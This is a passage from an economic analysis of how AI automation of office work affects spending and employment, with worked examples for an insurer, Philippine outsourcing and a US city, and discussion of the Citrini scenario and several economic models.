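| Shareholders | 20 | Households, pension funds, foreign owners | From the next dividend, though pension savers may wait decades | Wherever owners live |

Suppose policyholders and staff spend half of what they gain after tax, and half of the investment goes to domestic firms. Half of the shareholders live abroad, and the others spend 35 cents of each euro they receive. The government saves its 11 cents. Then 26.5 cents of each euro of saved payroll return as domestic spending in a year, or €5.3 million in total.

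The displaced handlers cut their spending by less than that in three of these four cases:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of the 500 find work after six months | €1.38 million | €2.52 million |
| Nobody finds work | €3.90 million | €7.00 million |

The second-year figures assume that handlers who find new jobs are paid 10 percent less, and that their households cut spending by the full €2,800 of take-home pay they lose. Handlers still out of work have no benefits left and cut their spending by €14,000 each. National spending falls on balance only if handlers are still out of work when their benefits end.

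The first-year comparison looks good partly because the government bears some of the cost. For each handler who finds no work that year, the government loses €12,000 in tax and contributions and pays €8,400 in benefits, a total of 51 cents per euro of saved wages. It recovers about 14 cents by taxing the insurer's profits and the remaining handlers' pay rises. National spending rises by about 7 cents if the government borrows the other 37 cents, but falls by 30 cents if it cuts its own spending by that amount instead. Severance would use up at least €1.5 million of the insurer's first-year saving.

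Prices matter almost as much. The French firms that Genre and Parpais describe did not expect to cut their prices by much. If the insurer keeps premiums unchanged and shareholders get the extra profit after tax, about 17 cents return as spending instead of 26.5.

Hardly any of the saved payroll reaches the station district. The district loses €1 million a year and gains only what the remaining handlers spend there out of a pay rise.

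### Why income matches output but demand can fall short

Every sale is income for someone, so the value of what a country produces equals the income it generates. National accounts divide that income into wages, profits and taxes on production. If the insurer sells as many policies as before and pays €20 million less in wages, that €20 million must go to profit, lower prices for customers or payments to suppliers.

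People won't necessarily spend the income they receive. In a hypothetical closed economy that produces 100 a year, workers receive 60 and spend 90 percent of it, owners receive 40 and spend 35 percent, and firms invest 32. Total spending is 54 + 14 + 32 = 100, so firms sell everything they make.

Automation now moves 10 from workers to owners. Workers spend 45 and owners 17.5, and with the same investment the total is 94.5. The accounts still balance, because statisticians record the unsold 5.5 as investment in stocks. But the firms didn't want those stocks, and a hairdresser can't store haircuts at all. Firms cut production, which cuts incomes, which cuts spending again. Households now spend 62.5 percent of all income, so output settles where the other 37.5 percent equals investment:

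output = 32/0.375 = 85.3

If firms had raised their investment from 32 to 37.5, output would have stayed at 100. Extra government spending or exports could have filled the gap too. A shortfall therefore occurs only if income moves to people who save more of it and neither investment nor policy responds.

### Ghost GDP and the spiral without a brake

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo, dated June 2028, that describes an extreme shortfall. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent, shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. Citrini Research presented it as a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed that week's stock market dip to it.

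The memo's best-known phrase is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the seller of a service receives whatever the buyer spends, and a business soon stops producing a service that nobody buys. The machines' owners spend money on discretionary goods, even though, as Citrini Research jokes, the machines do not. The idea makes sense only as a claim that the owners save most of the money and nobody borrows it to spend.

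In the scenario, companies lay off staff and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers buy more AI to protect their margins. Citrini Research calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

In the paper's example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. The extra AI spending accounts for only half of the $30 million saved, and it is also income for chip makers and power companies. The other $15 million goes to owners, customers or the tax office.

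The scenario's figures for lost spending also look too high. In the scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Citrini Research attributes 75 percent of such spending to white-collar workers, so 2 percent of those workers, spending the average amount, would account for 1.5 percent of the total. For the cut to reach 3 percent, the people laid off would need to have spent twice the white-collar average and then stopped all discretionary spending. Bank records suggest that high earners with ample savings cut back far less than that. People still in work could also spend less out of fear, but there is little evidence of that so far.

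The most important claim is that displaced people won't find comparable work, because AI will also learn the jobs they might move to. In the memo, a product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber at $45,000. Past recoveries can't settle whether this claim is right, because the argument is that AI differs from earlier technologies. Employment data so far show slower hiring of young people and no wave of layoffs, which is also what we would expect early in the memo's scenario.

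Even if Citrini Research is right about this, the loop has a limit. A company can automate each job only once, so the layoffs end when it runs out of jobs that AI can do. The loss could still be very large by then.

### Citadel's reply

Two days later, Frank Flight replied for Citadel Securities, a US trading firm, in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the argument, which mixes evidence about early 2026 with claims about how economies adjust.

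The evidence includes an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers over a year, and surveys showing stable daily use of generative AI at work. This shows that the crisis had not begun in February 2026. Citrini Research had said the same.

Flight also expects the cost of computing to slow automation. Replacing white-collar workers on a large scale would need far more computing, which would push up its price until people became cheaper for some tasks. In the earlier example, AI drafts a claims letter for €3 and the handler's check costs €6.25, while having a person write the letter costs €25. The price of computing would have to rise more than sixfold, taking the cost of the AI draft to €18.75, before the insurer went back to having people write the letters. A smaller rise would be enough for tasks that need a lot of computing or careful checking.

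His argument about speed is stronger. Firms usually adopt a technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Even if software improves itself, a company's contracts and procedures change more slowly. Slower adoption gives displaced workers more time to find jobs, and in the insurer's case, whether they find them determines whether national spending rises or falls.

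Flight mainly argues that higher productivity lowers costs, so customers pay less or owners earn more, and both groups spend the gain. He says Citrini's scenario requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend nothing. Requiring owners to spend nothing is too strong. In the closed economy above, owners spent 35 percent of their income, workers lost only a sixth of theirs at first, and output still fell by almost 15 percent. The shortfall requires only that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do and that nothing fills the gap. But it shrinks as owners spend more, and Citrini Research gives no good reason why investment would fail to respond.

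Flight also cites John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose, but people wanted more and better goods and went on working. That is a good reason to expect demand to recover over decades, but it provides little evidence about demand in the three years after a layoff.

British history fits neither side well. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Workers waited a long time for their share of the gains, which counts against arguments that rely on prices falling quickly. Yet output kept growing, so stagnant wages alone don't cause demand to collapse.

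*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) is a rival memo with the same fictional date, in which unemployment is 3.1 percent. Both memos are more useful as lists of assumptions to check than as forecasts.

### Firms that lay off each other's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* asks why companies would keep automating if they could see that it was destroying their own market. In the model, N identical firms sell to customers who include their workers. Each firm has L tasks and one worker per task, and firm j automates a share αⱼ of them. Total spending on the firms' output is

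D = A + λwL[N − (1 − η)(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ)], with n = N

A is spending that doesn't depend on these workers' wages. Each automated task reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the spending share and η is the replaced share, as in the paper's shorter formula.

The firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N, because all N firms share the fall in sales equally. It keeps the whole saving, w − c, where c is the cost of the AI. Each further task is harder to automate, and the parameter k measures how fast that difficulty grows. A firm deciding alone automates the share

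α = (w − c − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and choose

α = (w − c − ℓ)/k

Suppose ten firms pay €40,000 a post, AI costs €12,000 a post, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. These proportions follow the paper's illustration. Automating a post saves a firm €28,000 and reduces the sector's sales by €14,000, of which the firm loses €1,400. If k is €56,000, each firm automates 47.5 percent of its posts, although all ten would earn more at 25 percent. Each firm gains about €330 per original post from automation, compared with €1,750 if all ten stopped at 25 percent. A firm wouldn't benefit from automating less on its own, because it would still lose the customers that the other nine had laid off.

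The result depends heavily on treating the economy as one sector. A λ of 0.5 means workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. For insurance, 3 percent would be more realistic, and ten insurers would then automate about 50 percent of posts if each decided alone and 48.5 percent if they decided together. An agreement among insurers would barely help, because most of the lost spending would have gone to cafés, landlords and supermarkets. The paper argues that a single-sector model therefore understates the problem. But the model also leaves out businesses that gain from cheaper services or hire displaced workers, and nobody in it spends the money firms pay for AI.

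When demand falls in the model, every firm keeps producing the same amount, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Automation eliminates jobs, but the fall in demand doesn't eliminate any more. An analyst therefore can't use the model to estimate how many café workers will lose their jobs, though it explains why companies might automate more than is good for them.

The model also holds wages fixed. If laid-off workers accept lower pay, people become cheaper relative to AI and firms automate less. An extension of the model lets wages fall, which narrows the gap between how much firms automate when they decide separately and how much they would automate if they decided jointly. Wages would have to fall nearly to the cost of the AI to close the gap completely, and that would leave workers with little to spend.

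The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spend 35 percent of their profits there, lost sales per automated post fall from €14,000 to about €6,460. An analyst should therefore treat ℓ as a gross figure and estimate the owners' spending separately.

### When the loop fades and when it explodes

The March 2026 version of Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) is a stress test of the whole US economy. Its consumption equation resembles the closed economy above:

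C = [cs + (1 − c)(1 − s)]Y

If labour receives 56 percent of income and workers spend 85 percent of their wages, consumption is 54 percent of output. Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to owners lowers consumption by 0.7 percent of output.

The two spending rates in the equation must add up to 1, so owners spend only 15 percent of their income, though Meng and Chen cite estimates of 30 to 40 percent. At 35 percent, each point would lower consumption by 0.5 percent of output, so their version makes the effect 40 percent larger. They chose it deliberately because a stress test should be severe.

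In the model, growing AI capability directly reduces labour's share of income. Consumption then falls, profit margins shrink, and firms automate more to restore them, which reduces labour's share again. New tasks for people raise labour's share, and the loop fades if they restore labour income as fast as automation removes it. The loop escalates if AI capability grows faster than a threshold, because each round of displacement then causes a larger one. The threshold is higher when new tasks appear faster, when owners spend more, and when rules or practical obstacles slow the use of AI.

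| Yearly growth of AI capability | What happens over ten years without a policy response |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | Labour's share declines slowly and new tasks make up for part of the loss |
| 20 percent | Consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent |
| 40 percent | The loop explodes and consumption falls by 15 to 30 percent |

For comparison, US consumption fell 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, by their figures.

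Meng and Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displacement. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges from which they drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

No agreed scale exists for measuring AI capability growth as 5 or 40 percent a year, so nobody can say which side of the threshold the economy is on. The descriptions of the 20 percent run also differ. In one passage labour's share falls by 20 to 40 percent, and in another it collapses towards zero if policy doesn't respond. An analyst can use the model to see which assumptions produce an explosion, but shouldn't copy its percentages into an estimate.

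The evidence that such a loop has started is weak. Wages grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure between 2019 and 2023, but they had also done so between 2015 and 2019. The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant, and the comparison covers only 22 broad occupation groups. Meng and Chen also point to a long fall in the velocity of money, which is how often each dollar changes hands in a year, but velocity also falls when the money supply grows faster than spending, as it did in 2020.

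In a December 2026 revision of the paper, Meng and Chen examine whether studies that find no clear fall in employment rule out large displacement. They compare the estimates with a benchmark in which all the working time that AI saves becomes lost employment. In their main re-estimate of one US comparison, the data are consistent with an effect of up to 0.39 per unit of AI use, which is above the benchmark of 0.36. Employment figures that show no clear decline are therefore still compatible with substantial displacement.

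### What has made up for lost work so far

The best evidence on offsetting job gains comes from earlier technologies, including the gains that Autor and Salomons found in industries whose suppliers became more productive. *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn, 2022) studies how technology replaced routine work in the European Union between 1999 and 2010. The technology displaced many workers, but lower prices and higher incomes raised demand for products, which created more jobs than were lost. This result depends on who received the gains and whether they spent them in Europe, which is a reason for caution with AI, because its suppliers and their owners are often elsewhere. Both studies also cover periods in which new work had years to appear.

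AI has also produced a large offset of its own through data-centre construction. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that this construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small relative to the sums involved because most of the money buys imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $70 on foreign chips, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6 percent with the spending that followed the related stock market boom, which suggests that owners spend some of their gains.

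Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimated that AI investment contributed about 0.4 percent to GDP growth, less than technology investment did in the late 1990s. He warns that headline figures often combine several years of planned spending, and that some of the money would have gone to other computer equipment anyway. His figure measures growth and Furman's measures the level of GDP, so they shouldn't be averaged.

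An analyst can use the consumption equation to estimate how much displacement this could hide. If a one-point fall in labour's share lowers consumption by 0.5 to 0.7 percent of output, Furman's 0.3 percent offsets a fall of about half a point. The 10-point fall that Citrini Research imagined would need an offset around twenty times as large. Construction also has to continue at the same pace to keep filling the gap. If companies build less next year, GDP loses part of the boost while the displaced workers may still be without pay.

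### What interest rates, benefits and transfers can do

A central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages firms to invest and owners to save less. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model to test how much this matters. Workers in the model spend all their pay, while owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, automation changes output in the long run by

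new output/old output = old capital share/new capital share

When capital's share rises from 40 to 43 percent, output falls by 7 percent, even though automation would let the economy produce 10 percent more at full employment. If the central bank instead sets the interest rate that maintains full employment, output rises by 10 percent. Workers' consumption drops at first but ends above its starting level.

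If labour's share fell from 56 to 46 percent, as in Citrini Research's scenario, and interest rates didn't respond, output would fall by 19 percent in this model. Lower rates would help if they led another employer to hire a product manager replaced by AI. Citrini argues that even zero rates wouldn't help because they can't stop an AI agent doing the product manager's original job for $200 a month, but that doesn't rule out a new job elsewhere.

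But rate cuts have limits. Automation can reduce employers' demand for labour, so full employment may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so real wages fall only if prices rise, and the central bank must choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Once the first wave of investment is over, weak consumption may also require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank in the model can't set. Firms in the model already automate everything they can, whereas real firms might use cheap loans to automate more.

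Fornaro and Wolf also assume a closed economy in which any worker can do any job that needs a person. In practice, builders and other businesses whose customers borrow benefit most from a rate cut, and a claims handler may not be able to work for them.

Unemployment insurance starts paying without any new law, which makes it much faster than most policies. It also keeps recipients' spending fairly steady while it lasts, as the bank records showed. But it is designed for temporary gaps between jobs. It pays nothing to a handler who has found work at 10 percent lower pay, and usually nothing to a graduate no insurer ever hired. If most displacement happens through unfilled vacancies, benefits will replace little of the lost income.

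Governments can extend benefits or send money to households directly, but Meng and Chen expect new transfers to take one to three years to arrive, and retraining programmes three to ten. A transfer adds to demand if the government borrows the money or taxes people who would have saved it, but taxing other workers mostly moves spending from one household to another. Automation also makes transfers harder to finance, because governments tax wages heavily. In Citrini's scenario, federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast just when more people need help.

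Fornaro and Wolf favour subsidies for employment, or equivalently lower taxes on labour. These raise workers' incomes and reduce employers' costs, so they both support spending and hold down inflation. In the model, owners pay for the subsidy through a tax. When the economy is already at full employment, however, the subsidy leads workers to consume more, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms invest less.

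*The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that a tax on each automated task would correct excessive automation, but a universal basic income wouldn't. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be €12,600 per post, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other nine firms. A basic income would still support demand, because it raises A in the demand equation, so firms would sell more while automating just as much.

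None of these policies would bring the handlers back to the station café, because they replace income, not journeys to work.

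## Countries that export office services

When an insurer automates its own claims department, most of the saved payroll stays in the insurer's country. If it automates work it had outsourced to Manila, the saving still goes to its shareholders and policyholders, but the Philippines loses the export income.

Several million jobs depend on such contracts. The Philippine outsourcing industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion of exports in 2025, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. India's industry is larger. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Roadmap 2028*, published in 2022 by the Philippine outsourcing association IBPAP, put India's share at 38 to 40 percent of the 9.0 to 9.5 million offshore jobs worldwide, or roughly 3.4 to 3.8 million.

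### A lost contract leaves no saving behind

Suppose 500 people in Manila handle an insurer's phone claims. The insurer pays their employer $20,000 a year for each of them, which is close to the average revenue per worker in Philippine contact centres. At 60 pesos to the dollar, the contract is worth ₱600 million a year. The table shows an invented split of that money.

| Where the money goes | ₱ million | Stays in the Philippines |
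|---|---|---|
| Staff pay | 240 | 240 |
| Office rent, power and local services | 120 | 120 |
| Imported software and equipment | 90 | 0 |
| Profits and tax | 150 | 75 |
| Total | 600 | 435 |

It is realistic to assume that a high share of the value of office service exports stays in the exporting country. Tsang (2025) used the Philippines' 2022 input-output table in *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines* and found that outsourcing and finance keep more value added at home and need fewer imports than manufacturing or tourism.

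If the insurer replaces the whole service with AI, the Philippines loses ₱435 million of income a year. In the earlier example of an insurer automating at home, the country had a net gain once 100 of the 500 handlers had found work at their old pay. Here, even if all 500 found work at their old pay, the country would recover only ₱240 million. It would recover the rest only when the landlord, the suppliers and the employer found other customers.

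A standard input-output multiplier suits this case better than it suits automation at home, because the Manila employer loses sales. It would be misleading if the employer automated the work itself and kept the contract, for example by paying a foreign supplier ₱60 million for AI that replaces half the staff while keeping the office the same size.

| What happens to half the work | Change in export income | Change in local income |
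|---|---|---|
| The client takes it back and uses its own AI | −₱300 million | −₱218 million |
| The Manila employer automates it and keeps its price | None | −₱90 million |
| The Manila employer automates it and gives the client the saving | −₱60 million | −₱120 million |

An employer that bills by the hour loses revenue when AI reduces the hours worked, while one that bills per settled claim can keep it. Payment by results therefore protects export income better than it protects jobs. Clients increasingly pay this way, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*.

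### From the exchange rate to the food stall

Outsourcing firms earn dollars and change many of them into pesos to pay staff and rent. If they earn fewer dollars, the peso weakens unless other dollar income rises or the central bank sells reserves. A weaker peso makes Filipino workers cheaper for foreign clients, which should save some contracts. In the example, ₱720,000 of the cost per worker is in pesos and $8,000 is in dollars, so at e pesos to the dollar the price is

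price = $8,000 + ₱720,000/e

At 60 pesos to the dollar, this is $20,000. At 62 it is about $19,600, only 2 percent less. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent. The peso would have to fall to about 103 to the dollar to match even a 25 percent cut. The government's budget planners assume an average of 60 to 62 from 2026 to 2030 (DBCC, 2026).

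A weaker peso also spreads the loss to people who have never worked for a foreign client. If the exchange rate moves from 60 to 62 pesos per dollar, imports such as fuel cost 3.3 percent more in pesos, and bus operators and food sellers have to absorb the increase or pass it on. Other exporters gain, because each dollar they earn buys more pesos.

Local losses spread the same way as in the insurer's city, but they can concentrate at unusual hours. Around 75 percent of the industry's clients are in the United States, according to a World Bank report covered in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), so many agents work at night. If each of the 500 agents spends ₱150 on food near the office on 240 nights a year, nearby sellers take in ₱18 million a year. A stall that opens at 2 a.m. for agents has few other customers, so its sales could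 fall almost as fast as the number of agents. Agents who work from home have already stopped buying there. The ₱18 million is already counted in the agents' lost pay.

Landlords near the offices lose tenants if agents who lose their jobs move in with relatives or return to their home provinces. Most of that loss would fall on Metro Manila, which had 70 to 75 percent of the industry's workers in 2022, though IBPAP wanted more than half of new jobs to go elsewhere. Bengaluru and Hyderabad have similar clusters of offices, but a software engineer there earns more than a call-centre agent, so each job lost there should remove more local spending.

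Office developers can lose business even while outsourcing employment grows, because demand for additional space depends on how fast the industry adds workers. In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry accounted for 44 percent of new demand for office space in the second quarter of 2022. The industry added about 70,000 workers in 2025, and a contact-centre association's report forecasts growth of 2.6 percent in 2026, or about 49,000 workers. If space per worker stayed the same, the industry's demand for additional space would fall by 30 percent.

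The Philippines' 2024 ban on offshore gaming operators is only partly comparable to AI automation of office services. Like office-service exporters, those companies sold to customers abroad and rented offices in Manila. But many of their workers were foreigners who took all their spending with them when they left, while Filipino agents who lose their jobs usually stay and still spend some money locally.

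### Fewer call-centre jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

In October 2026 Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, estimated that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62. But employment in Philippine contact centres rose from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026).

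Both figures can be right. The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, and employers there may be moving some of the remaining work abroad. If the Philippines had 15 percent of the world's call-centre jobs and grew by 8 percent over the period, a 7.6 percent fall everywhere else would produce the global figure. AI could encourage such moves. Fortune describes earlier research in which automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. It also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI may now be making labour easier to trade across borders in the same way.

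The figures also cover different work. The Philippine count comes from the contact-centre association and includes finance, personnel work and content moderation, so call-centre jobs could have stagnated while the others grew. Revelio Labs found that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT's launch, while other white-collar work there has continued to grow. Without separate figures for Philippine call centres, an analyst can't tell whether they follow the same pattern.

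The association's president said the growth counters the idea that AI displaces workers, but the 60,000 increase is measured against the year before, not against what employment would have been without AI. Revenue in the segment rose 6.9 percent in 2025, from $31.7 billion to $33.9 billion. If revenue per worker had stayed the same, the segment would have needed about 52,000 more workers than it had. AI could explain some of that gap, but so could higher prices or a shift to better-paid work. The gap could also understate displacement if clients cited AI to demand lower prices.

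Across the whole industry, the gap between revenue growth and employment growth narrowed from 1 percentage point in 2023 to 0.6 points in 2025, according to Nearshore Americas. The publication describes the gap as widening, but the increase, to 1.7 points, is a forecast for 2026.

The industry's lower targets are also weaker evidence than they appear. In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) projected between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers by 2028, down from its 2022 target of 2.5 million. Zapanta, in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*, links the slower growth partly to AI. But the 2.5 million was the most optimistic of the three scenarios in the 2022 roadmap. The baseline was 2.1 million and the pessimistic case 1.8 million, almost the same as the new range. An analyst who used 2.5 million as the baseline would count at least 360,000 missing jobs, most of which were never in the roadmap's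 own baseline.

At the low end of the new range, there would still be fewer workers than in 2025, though AI would not necessarily be the cause. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points to US proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, which could lead clients to postpone expansion before any rule takes effect.

Headcounts can also include people who have stopped earning. Philippine employers may put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, during which they remain employed but do not work and are usually unpaid. The US company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees who filed a complaint said the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. Nearshore Americas does not report that AI caused the cancellation. Whatever the cause, an analyst should count such workers as having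 lost their pay, with no severance to replace it in the first months.

A large Indian IT company's total headcount includes employees in other countries, so an estimate for Hyderabad has to use the net change in staff in that city.

Call-centre workers who find another job don't always return to their previous level of spending. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of the call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

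### Claims that each job supports two or three others

The industry has long said that it supports far more jobs than it provides. In 2016 IBPAP's president claimed more than three additional jobs for every direct one (CCAP, *IT-BPM to create 2.6M jobs in 5 yrs*, 2016). The 2022 roadmap set a target of 1.1 million direct jobs and 2.7 million indirect ones, or about 2.5 indirect jobs for each direct job. That year the association also gave a figure of up to 3 million indirect jobs, in retail, hospitality, infrastructure, transport and property (BusinessMirror, *IBPAP projects 1.1 million direct countryside jobs in next 6 years*, 2022).

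The roadmap's 2.7 million jobs are a goal, not an observed count. All these claims appear to be gross figures, since they don't subtract the work that cooks, drivers and builders would have had anyway. They are also well above most multipliers measured for US cities.

However, a high ratio is more plausible in the Philippines than in the United States, because an export worker may earn several times as much as the people who serve them. In the example, average pay is ₱480,000 a year. If a worker spends 60 percent of it on local services, and 60 percent of that spending goes to pay people who earn ₱180,000, it supports almost one job. The employer's local purchases come to ₱240,000 per worker. If half of that also goes to pay people at that level, it supports another 0.7 jobs. Later rounds of spending could push the total above two. A rich-country multiplier could therefore be too low for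 Manila, even if the association's figure is too high.

Input-output studies support part of the industry's case. *An Analysis of the Philippine Business Process Outsourcing Industry* (Magtibay-Ramos, Estrada and Felipe) found that outsourcing did little to stimulate production in other sectors, but that higher outsourcing revenue would considerably raise total wages in those sectors as well as in outsourcing. That study dates from the industry's early years. Tsang found stronger links to suppliers by 2022, partly because firms bought more from domestic suppliers, though the input-output table's category for outsourcing also covers other business services. Tsang's multipliers exclude workers' spending, so they don't show how many food sellers or drivers an outsourcing worker supports.

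### When lost income does not show up as lost jobs

Many people in developing countries can't afford to be unemployed for long. They turn to informal work, such as selling food or driving without a formal contract, so total employment may hardly change when export jobs disappear.

Suppose ten food stalls outside an office share sales of ₱20,000 a night, or ₱2,000 each. The employer lays off some of its agents, sales fall to ₱16,000, and two of the laid-off agents open stalls. Each of the twelve stalls now takes ₱1,333, a third less than before, even though the number of people selling food has risen by a fifth. An estimate of the loss should therefore start from informal workers' earnings and hours, not from the number of jobs.

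Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, built a model of this adjustment for Latin America. Formal firms use capital, workers and imported AI. Informal businesses use only labour, and their output is

Y = A × L^0.65

where L is informal labour and A is productivity. If L rises by 10 percent, output rises by only 6.4 percent, so output per worker falls by 3.3 percent even before prices change. Prices may then fall too, if customers have less to spend.

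Whether cheaper AI pushes people into informal work depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily formal firms replace workers with AI when its relative price falls. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers, and more people turn to informal work. If it is below 1, AI makes formal workers more useful, and firms want more AI and more formal workers. Because there are no direct estimates for Latin America, the paper uses values from 0.8 to 1.6, covering both cases.

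The model fits a Manila employer that buys AI for its own use better than one that loses its client. In its main version, cheaper AI raises formal output and reduces the country's foreign debt, whether AI replaces workers or complements them. Automation by a foreign client has the opposite effect, because the exporter loses sales and the country loses dollars. Montes-Rojas and colleagues also assume that workers move freely between formal and informal work and earn the same wage in both, so the model leaves out the pay cut an agent takes when the only job available is at a food stall.

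## A worked estimate for one city

Suppose a large US city loses 10,000 office jobs to AI, spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the jobs paid an average of $120,000 a year. An analyst wants to estimate how many jobs in restaurants, shops, salons and other local services the city will lose as a result by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2031.

This example is hypothetical. "The city" means the whole area from which its offices draw staff, so lunch spending that moves from downtown to a suburb does not count as a loss. The baseline is the same city with the 10,000 jobs still in place. That figure excludes jobs that employers would have cut anyway. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

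By the end of 2027, 5,000 jobs have gone, and the average loss happened six months before that date. By the end of 2031, all 10,000 have gone, and the average loss happened four years before.

### The calculation

local jobs lost = N × (M/V) × [(1 − x)(K + s(H − K)) + xsY + E − R]

- N is the number of office jobs gone.
- Y is the yearly take-home pay of one such job.
- H is the yearly fall in spending by a displaced worker's household.
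- K is the part of H that the worker used to spend because of going to work.
- s is the share of other household spending that goes to local services in the city.
- x is the share of households missing from the city because of the job losses.
- E is what the employer stops buying from local services, per job.
- R is what comes back to local services out of the employer's savings, per job.
- M covers the later rounds of lost spending.
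- V is the loss of yearly sales that leads local businesses to cut one job.

Two of these need their own formulas:

H = mY[u(1 − b) + (1 − u)c]

K = uk

u is the share of displaced workers still out of work, and b is the share of their take-home pay that benefits and severance replace. The others have found jobs at a pay cut of c. Households reduce their spending by m for each dollar of income they lose, and k is a worker's yearly spending on fares, lunches and coffee. The formula subtracts K from H before applying the local share, to avoid counting K twice.

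### Choosing the inputs

Take-home pay is the easiest figure to estimate. Ganong and Noel put typical deductions from a US pay cheque at 7.65 percent for payroll tax and 15 percent for income tax, which would leave about $92,800 of a $120,000 salary. People who earn that much in a large city usually pay more tax, so $84,000 is a better central value.

The low value for the share still out of work after one year is about 35 percent, based on two sources. In Ganong and Noel's data, 18.8 percent of people with two months of benefits left found a job that month. At that rate, if layoffs were spread evenly over a year, 37 percent of the group would still be out of work at the end of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) found that 34 percent of long-serving workers who had lost a job in the previous three years were without one in January 2026. The central value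 is 50 percent because many of these office workers would be looking for similar jobs at the same time.

Pay in the new job is harder to estimate because the best sources disagree about the workers in this case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes research that followed more than 20,000 Americans. Over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job. Losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers. The Chicago Fed's *The High and Lasting Costs of Job Displacement* (2024) instead found larger losses for graduates. After ten years, displaced workers with a bachelor's degree earned 36 percent less than graduates who had kept their jobs, compared with 18 percent less for workers without a degree.

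The Chicago Fed study covers people who had worked full time for the same employer for at least two years and lost their jobs for any reason except performance. The Goldman study selects people by whether technology was shrinking their occupation, which is closer to AI displacement, but its low-loss group is younger than many $120,000 earners. Neither study is clearly the better guide, so the five-year range runs from 5 to 36 percent.

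Recent data don't support the optimistic end. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in January 2026, about 49 percent of displaced Americans who had moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as they had in the old job, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

For the spending response, *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) combines records from Denmark's largest bank with government data. Over two years, households cut spending by 30 percent of the income they lost, net of benefits. Lower saving and withdrawals covered about 50 percent of the loss, private transfers and other income 10 percent, a partner's extra work 5 percent, and lower debt payments the remaining 5 percent.

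Danes can draw unemployment benefits for two years, and white-collar staff there usually get three to six months' notice. Only about 45 percent of the long-serving Americans in the displacement survey received written notice. American households may therefore cut back sooner, though $120,000 earners tend to have more savings than most. After four years savings matter much less, and the central response rises to 75 percent.

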